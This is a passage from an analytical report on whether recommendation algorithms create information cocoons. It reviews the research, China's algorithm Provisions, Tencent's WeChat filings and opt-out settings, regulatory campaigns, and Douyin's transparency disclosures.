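More recent work suggests that the degree of narrowing depends on the algorithm. Wang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *Understanding the Information Cocoon*, ran seven news recommenders through repeated rounds with simulated clicks, using data from Microsoft News and a Norwegian newspaper site. Most gradually reduced the range of topics. On the Microsoft data, which has 20 news categories, the models NAML and TANR each covered between four and five categories in a list of 20 recommendations, but TANR's were spread more evenly, with an entropy of 1.64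 against NAML's 1.25.

Popularity, as well as personalisation, may affect how varied content is. In *信息平台的内容封闭性传导效应及机制研究*, Xu Xiang and Long Jing (2024) sorted content from the news app Toutiao into 46 levels of popularity and measured how concentrated each level was. Concentration tended to spread between levels of similar popularity. The study measured the content on the platform, not what individual users saw.

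Some studies contradict the idea that recommendation algorithms create information cocoons. A 2014 study of MovieLens found that the variety of films recommended to long-term users declined, but declined faster for users who ignored the recommendations. Fu and colleagues reported in 2024 that heavy users of a Chinese video platform did not fall into filter bubbles.

Wang Huanchao's claim is therefore too strong if it means that nobody has found algorithms narrowing people's topics. A weaker reading, that nobody has proved algorithms are the main cause, is easier to defend because people also narrow their own topics, and none of these studies measures how much algorithms and users each contribute on a live platform.

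### Narrow topics and divided opinions

A narrow feed does not necessarily make people's opinions more extreme, though critics often assume it does. Someone who watches only cooking videos has a topic entropy of zero but may have moderate politics. A reader can also get a high entropy score by reading about elections, science and sport from a single partisan outlet.

Research on cocoons often blurs this difference. Yong Li, who led the Tsinghua study, says that cocoons worsen social polarisation, but the entropy measure does not test that. Wang, Huang and Sang take repeated clicks on familiar news categories as a sign of polarised opinion, but a football fan can keep clicking on football news without holding extreme views. Kayla Li found that users' posts became less negative and infers that they met less material that challenged their attitudes, but people may post more cheerfully for many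 reasons.

Wang Huanchao's scepticism is better founded here. Qu Runze and Xu Jinghong note in *解构“信息茧房”* (2026) that experiments which change only the algorithm mostly alter what people see, not their attitudes. A 2023 study they cite found like-minded sources on Facebook "prevalent but not polarizing". Dubois and Renna argue in *Echo Chambers and Filter Bubbles Don’t Reflect Our Media Environment* (2023) that neither metaphor describes most people's experience of online media.

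Simulations suggest that the outcome depends on how people behave as well as what they see. In the model from *Mechanistic interplay between information spreading and opinion polarization* (Oliveira, de Arruda and Moreno, 2026), users with a restricted supply of information could stay polarised or become less so, depending on how they posted. Chen, Qiu and He (2025), in *The information cocoon paradox*, studied online shoppers and found that cocoons brought members of a group closer together while widening the differences between groups. A study described in the University of Rochester's *Your social media feed is built to agree with you* (2026) suggests that algorithm design may still be part of the remedy.

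It is uncertain how far the political findings apply to China, because most come from the United States, where two parties compete. Liu Qiang and Zhao note that political echo chambers are much less evident in the Netherlands, which has more than ten parties, and China's political system differs from both.

### Feeling enclosed

Much Chinese research relies on what users say about their own feeds. Qu and Xu surveyed 509 users of recommendation apps in August 2024. People who thought their apps were highly personalised tended to report a stronger cocoon, with a correlation of 0.35. Confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that supports one's existing beliefs, correlated more strongly with the cocoon, at 0.44. They also identified combinations of conditions that tended to accompany a strong cocoon. In one, high bias and little active searching were enough without personalisation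 as a core condition, which fits Wang Huanchao's view that human preference is partly to blame.

The survey cannot settle the matter, because it measures impressions at a single moment. Some of its questions also overlap: one item on personalisation is about whether recommendations fit the user's interests, and one on cocoons is about whether online content usually matches the user's interests and views. A satisfied user might agree with both, producing a correlation even if the feed had not narrowed what they saw. Qu and Xu acknowledge that their data show associations, not causes, and that perceptions may differ from what platforms display.

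In *Development and Inspection of Algorithmic Information Cocoons Susceptibility Measurement Scale*, Cheng and Huang (2024) make a similar criticism of questionnaires that try to measure cocoons. They instead propose a 19-question scale to measure how susceptible a person is to cocoons. The scale could help identify who needs protection, but a researcher would still need viewing records to know whether anyone's feed had narrowed.

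### What the beehive would change

The two remedies for platforms in the essay's beehive alternative are already in the Provisions. Article 12 encourages providers to use 内容去重 (removing duplicate content) and 打散干预 (dispersing similar items).

Both remedies address repetition more than narrowness. If a feed contains ten football videos and two about cooking, dispersal places the cooking videos between the football ones instead of at the end, so a user who leaves early may see more variety. Someone who watches all twelve still sees ten about football, and the entropy is unchanged. Removing duplicates helps if several of the football videos are copies, but the platform can replace them with other football videos.

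To widen the feed, a platform has to change which items it considers. Hou and colleagues tried this on iQiyi, a large Chinese video service where one of them worked. For one week in November 2020, they changed one of the main methods for finding videos to fill two prominent positions on the landing page. The method usually returned the five most relevant videos, but for a random 5% of users it returned five picked at random from the top ten. These users played 73.22% of the recommended videos they clicked on, against 73.12% for everyone else, and their viewing time averaged 61.37 minutes, against 61.33.

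The difference in plays is tiny but statistically significant, and would amount to about 150,000 extra plays a day. The test did not measure whether users watched a wider range of subjects, but it suggests that a platform can loosen its recommendations slightly without losing its audience, which weakens the commercial excuse for leaving them narrow.

This work also answers Wang Huanchao's complaint about negative concepts. Hou and colleagues began with a purely negative idea, defined it precisely enough to find cocoons on real websites, and used it to design a remedy. The beehive needs the same precision, because without a specified way to check, a company could call almost any feed diverse, transparent and collaborative. Qu and Xu suggest measures that regulators could ask platforms to publish, such as the variety of sources and viewpoints and how often similar items appear in succession.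 They also suggest having outsiders assess the results.

### Whether users should share responsibility

Holding users partly to blame for information cocoons can arguably be reconciled with Article 7, which puts primary responsibility on the provider, because someone can help cause a problem without being legally answerable for it. Wang Huanchao gives users tasks, and nothing in the Provisions prevents users from doing them. Some remedies depend on users. A dislike button corrects a feed only if people press it, and the Article 17 right to delete interest tags does not help someone who never opens the settings.

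That reply justifies asking users to help, but they have less power than the provider, which chooses the default settings and can alter the feed for millions of people at once, as the iQiyi test shows. Yong Li says that most users do not know when they are in a cocoon and that even those who try to get out may struggle to do so alone, and calls for government regulation. Worrying about algorithms does not necessarily change users' habits either. In *算法悖论与制度因应*, a large survey of Chinese users, Xu Ke and Cheng Hua (2022) found a contradiction between people's concerns about algorithms and their behaviour. They recommend teaching people to understand algorithms and making the algorithms more transparent.

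The larger problem is that neither Article 7 nor the advice in Article 12 specifies how varied a feed must be. Unless regulators set a standard, a platform could cite its users' habits as a reason to leave the feed as it is.

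## What changed in WeChat and other Tencent products

The Provisions set no standard for variety to check Tencent's feeds against, so evidence of change has to come from the company's algorithm filings, the controls it gives users and how regulators have treated it.

### Tencent's first two registry entries

On 12 August 2022 the CAC published its first list of filed algorithms, the *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）*. The newsletter Interconnected copied it into a public document. The list has 30 rows, 17 of them for personalised recommendation. The last two rows belong to Shenzhen Tencent Computer Systems. They cover the main headlines in the Tencent News app and Top Stories (看一看), WeChat's feed of recommended articles and videos.

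The Top Stories algorithm recommends items that may interest a user, based on data such as their browsing history, the public accounts they follow and the content they have marked with WeChat's 在看 button, which signals that an article is worth reading. Following an account or pressing the button may therefore change what the feed offers later. But "such as" (等) leaves the list open, so the entry doesn't rule out other data, such as searches or location.

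The entry also doesn't say how much weight each signal gets. Suppose the feed scores articles on two signals, each between 0 and 1: whether the user follows the account, and how closely the topic matches their browsing. Article A scores 1 for following and 0.2 for browsing, while article B scores 0 and 0.9. If following counts for 70% of the total and browsing for 30%, A scores 0.76 and B scores 0.27, so A ranks first. With the weights reversed, B ranks first with 0.63 to A's 0.44. Both feeds would fit Tencent's description, but the first would mostly reflect which accounts the user chose to follow, and the second their browsing habits. The entry also omits the training data and the type of model.

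The Tencent News entry is shorter. It describes an algorithm that selects high-quality news for the headlines section and orders it through "intervention strategies" (干预策略). It doesn't mention data about user behavior, unlike the entries for the three other ranking algorithms on the list, which are used for Weibo's and Baidu's trending lists and a product chart on the shopping site Tmall.

An intervention could be an editor moving a story up by hand or a rule that automatically favours certain publishers. The entry does not identify who intervenes or define what counts as high quality. A reader could not tell from Tencent's description whether an intervention is the kind that Article 11 of the Provisions requires or the manipulation that Article 14 forbids.

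Channels (视频号), WeChat's short-video service, is not on the list, although its competitors Douyin and Kuaishou are. Interconnected noticed other omissions, including Tencent's workplace app WeCom, the video site Bilibili and the shopping platforms JD and Pinduoduo. These omissions prove little, because the CAC kept adding algorithms, with a further list of 39 in April 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert. It is unclear whether or when Tencent filed the Channels algorithm.

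### What users can turn off

By mid-March 2022, about two weeks after the Provisions took effect, WeChat had an option to turn off recommendation algorithms, as did Douyin, Baidu and Taobao, according to TechNode (2022). TechNode does not explain where the option is in WeChat or what happens to the feed after a user turns recommendations off.

Such a switch could be hard to find. An IT professional, whose essay is translated in CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, went looking for the switches in several large apps and still needed some time to locate them. The essay argues that a function most people cannot find might as well not exist, and suggests requiring users' express permission before an app personalises anything. It describes tests of Taobao and the question-and-answer site Zhihu, so it is evidence about the industry in early 2022, not about WeChat in particular.

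Tencent's help page *Managing Your Weixin Services* explains how users can turn off Channels or Top Stories entirely, under Me > Settings > General > Manage Discover. Weixin, the mainland Chinese version of WeChat, operates both services even for people who use the international version. When a user turns one off, it disappears from the Discover tab, and Tencent clears the user's data from it "after a period of time", which the page does not define. The user can restore the service at any time.

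This stops the recommendations by removing the whole feed. Someone who wants to keep watching Channels without personalisation needs a different setting. The help page doesn't describe one, so it's unclear from the page whether that choice expires. Article 17 sets no period after which a provider may ask again or switch personalisation back on. Switching it back on automatically would be hard to reconcile with the article's requirement to stop the service once the user has turned it off.

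Because Article 17 does not require a full off switch, a platform could still rank videos by general popularity and record what people watch after they opt out. *Privacy in the WeChat Ecosystem Explained* (2023), which describes independent research by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, reports that using Channels sends Tencent data about clicks and pages and tracks the person's use of the app. That finding concerns ordinary use, and it is unclear whether opting out reduces this data collection. For users of the international version, the terms for Channels are in Weixin's privacy guidelines rather than WeChat's own privacy policy, according to Citizen Lab's *Should We Chat?* (2023).

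Independent researchers could test fairly easily whether an opt-out from personalisation lasts. They could give two accounts the same viewing history, turn off personalisation in one and compare the feeds for several months. If the feeds became similar again without anyone changing the setting, the opt-out had probably expired. Recording the data each account sent would show whether opting out had reduced collection.

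WeChat has a separate setting for personalised advertising, and Tencent made the ads easier to turn off after the Shanghai Consumer Council called them "extremely complicated" to disable. The council objected, SCMP reported, because users had to scroll to the bottom of the privacy policy to find the control. SCMP's *Consumer group questions Tencent over data privacy policy for WeChat personalised ads* describes continued pressure on the company over how it handled the data. Turning off personalised ads does not necessarily change the videos a user sees in Channels.

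### Which enforcement steps reached Tencent

Chinese regulators have enforced the rules on algorithms mainly through campaigns, in which officials spend a few months checking many companies for a list of problems. Provincial and city authorities do much of this work, so it matters that Tencent is based in Shenzhen.

| Date | Step | Tencent's position |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | National special action on algorithms | Within scope; results for Tencent unclear |
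| November 2024 to February 2025 | National campaign on platform algorithms | Within scope |
| May 2025 | CAC announces improvements by platforms | WeChat named, without details |
| August 2025 | Beijing regulator orders disclosure | No Tencent product among the six platforms named |
| September 2025 | Penalties over trending lists | Aimed at Weibo and Kuaishou |
| 2026 | Campaigns on AI misuse and short-video content | Tencent reports removing content |

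The 2022 notice, translated in DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* (2022), went to the Communist Party's provincial cyberspace offices. Tencent is based in Shenzhen, so the Guangdong provincial office would normally have supervised it.

The campaign of 2024 was more specific. The four departments behind the Provisions dated their notice 12 November and made it public on 24 November. They told companies to check and correct themselves by 14 February 2025. Cai Ming of the law firm Guantao, in *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*, lists the main targets:

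- repetitive recommendations that create information cocoons
- manipulated trending lists
- algorithms that harm delivery riders and similar workers
- price discrimination against loyal customers
- a lack of algorithmic services that benefit users

On cocoons, an accompanying checklist required companies to examine how users choose their interests and manage their tags, whether measures against addiction work, and how well the company protects personal information. The CAC also opened an email address for public complaints, as TechNode (2024) reported. Tencent's shares fell 1.7% on the Monday after the announcement, while the index of Chinese technology companies in Hong Kong fell 0.3%, according to Fortune (2024). The campaign may not have caused the fall, since Alibaba, which it also covered, rose that day.

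The CAC described the results on 22 May 2025, as Dou (2025) reports in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*. The CAC credited Douyin with a tool that shows users what they have recently viewed and lets them adjust their preferences. It said Xiaohongshu, a social and shopping app, had a similar tool with an "Explore More" button. It described WeChat, Weibo, Kuaishou and Bilibili together, saying only that they had improved several features that protect users' choices, increase variety and make algorithms more transparent. An official added that some features across the industry did not work well and that recommended content was still often poor.

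In August 2025 Beijing's internet regulator ordered the large platforms under its supervision to publish the principles, purposes and operation of their algorithms, a step that did not obviously affect Tencent. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025) names Douyin, Kuaishou, Baidu, Weibo, the delivery platform Meituan and the ride-hailing app Didi in the first batch. Article 16 had required much the same information since 2022, which suggests that officials were dissatisfied with what companies had published. The regulator collected the disclosures, including those of Tencent's competitors, on its official WeChat account.

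A month later the Beijing authority, guided by the CAC, warned Weibo and Kuaishou and ordered them to correct their trending lists, where officials had found too much celebrity gossip and trivia. *Platforms punished for lack of oversight* (Luo and Li, 2025) reports that the authority also held the people responsible to account. The penalty shows how regulators can use algorithm rules to decide which subjects deserve attention.

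In 2026 the CAC turned much of its attention to AI. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) describes a campaign that began in April against unfiled AI models, poor safety filters and unlabelled synthetic content. The campaign's stated targets did not include recommendation feeds.

Tencent's notices from late 2026 likewise concern the removal of content. In *腾讯公司关于开展网络视听节目传播生态治理公告* (2026), the company reports acting against more than 700,000 items and 5,000 accounts under the direction of the national and Guangdong broadcasting regulators. The items included illegal short dramas, pirated films and AI-altered versions of classic television series. WeChat also removed 26,117 items in a campaign against fake personas in short videos, according to 钛媒体's *微信：整治短视频虚假人设乱象，累计清理违规内容26117条*. Its penalties in that campaign included limiting how far a video could spread, which affects recommendation,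 but the published totals do not show how often WeChat used that penalty or whether anybody's feed became more varied.

### What Chen Yong promised

Tencent made its clearest public commitments on feeds between the end of the 2024–25 campaign and the CAC's May announcement. On 30 March 2025 Tencent vice president Chen Yong spoke at a session on algorithms at the China Internet Media Forum in Nanning. A CAC bureau hosted the session, and Douyin helped organise it. According to China Daily's *Algorithm discussion goes viral* (2025), executives from Alibaba, JD.com, Weibo, Meituan and Kuaishou also took part, and the subject reached the top of Weibo's search list that day.

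Chen said that Tencent was gradually building a wider set of features for "breaking the cocoon", with guidance for users. According to *今天，我们需要什么样的互联网算法* (Li Zhengwei, Lei Miaoxin and Zhou Shixing, 2025), these included an easy way to turn off personalised recommendation, a "not interested" response, an overall assessment of content diversity and a way to customise recommended categories. Chen said that Channels and other Tencent products had already introduced night-time reminders to rest, and that the company already offered a mode for minors, scam warnings for older people and accessible versions for people with impaired sight or hearing.

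The wording makes it hard to tell new features from old ones. WeChat already had an off option in 2022, so listing it among features under construction could mean that Tencent planned to make it easier to find, or that Chen was mixing existing tools with planned ones. The diversity assessment and custom categories sound newer and more useful. A diversity score could show users how narrow their feeds had become, and custom categories would let them ask for something else. But the CAC's May announcement did not mention either feature in WeChat, so the public evidence does not establish that Tencent delivered them. The night-time reminders, which address how long people watch but do not vary what they see, have better support, though only from the company itself.

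Chen compared algorithms to salt, which a cook has to measure carefully, but gave no launch dates or targets. At the same session, Meituan's representative made a more specific promise that outsiders can check. Riders would receive a warning after eight hours of work in a day, and the app would log them off after twelve.

At the end of the session, participants signed the Nanning declaration on "algorithms for good" (算法向善). Li Zhengwei and colleagues write that representatives of major internet companies signed it but do not name them, so it is unclear whether Tencent, which was on the programme, signed. The pledge they quote is too general to enforce, since it states that an algorithm's warmth depends on its developers' attitude and its cleanliness on practitioners' sense of responsibility.

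There is no evidence that the institute's research led to any of Tencent's features. Chen called for transparency, diversity and collaborative governance, which closely match the three qualities of the information beehive, but Chen's speech came about five months before Wang Huanchao's essay. The campaign is a more likely cause, since rival platforms introduced similar tools in the same months and regulators were asking all of them for these tools.

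### Douyin's fuller account

Douyin has explained its feed in much more detail. It announced ten transparency measures in January 2025 and opened a website on safety and trust in March, five months before the Beijing order. The website explains how the algorithm works and addresses common worries, including whether the app eavesdrops on users. Douyin later added an interactive demonstration, which Huanqiu's *抖音上线“算法体验”小程序* describes.

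The visitor plays an imaginary viewer and follows a video through the system. A "two-tower" model first narrows the available videos to a shortlist. One neural network represents the viewer as a list of numbers, another does the same for each video, and the system compares the lists to find likely matches, much as matrix factorisation does. A second model then scores and orders the shortlist. The visitor can turn a clock to see how recommendations change with the time of day, and move a slider that makes the list more varied by adding randomness.

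Douyin engineer Liu Chang told Wang Xiaowei (2025), in *平台算法从“黑箱”走向透明*, that the app directly predicts what each user will do with each video, such as finish it or press like. Liu said that, contrary to common belief, Douyin hardly relies on matching labels attached to people and videos. This weakens the Article 17 right to delete interest tags, because deleting one would do little to change a feed that barely uses them. Tencent's promised custom categories could have the same problem if Channels works similarly, unless the company builds the user's choice into the ranking itself.

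Tencent's two registry entries and Chen's speech are far less detailed than this account. The Top Stories entry lists three kinds of data, whereas Douyin names its models, shows the order in which they run and explains where randomness enters. Wang Xiaowei's survey of the new disclosures discusses Douyin, Meituan, Xiaohongshu and Weibo, but not Tencent.

Douyin's demonstration uses an invented viewer, so real users cannot see why a particular video reached them or check that the live feed works as shown. Wang Xiaowei reports complaints that some platforms' disclosures are disguised advertising, because the companies describe improvements without disclosing their core rules and call their algorithms ethical without outside supervision. Yang Yong, an investment manager interviewed for the article, says information cocoons may be rooted in some platforms' business models and questions how substantial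 their algorithm improvements would be.
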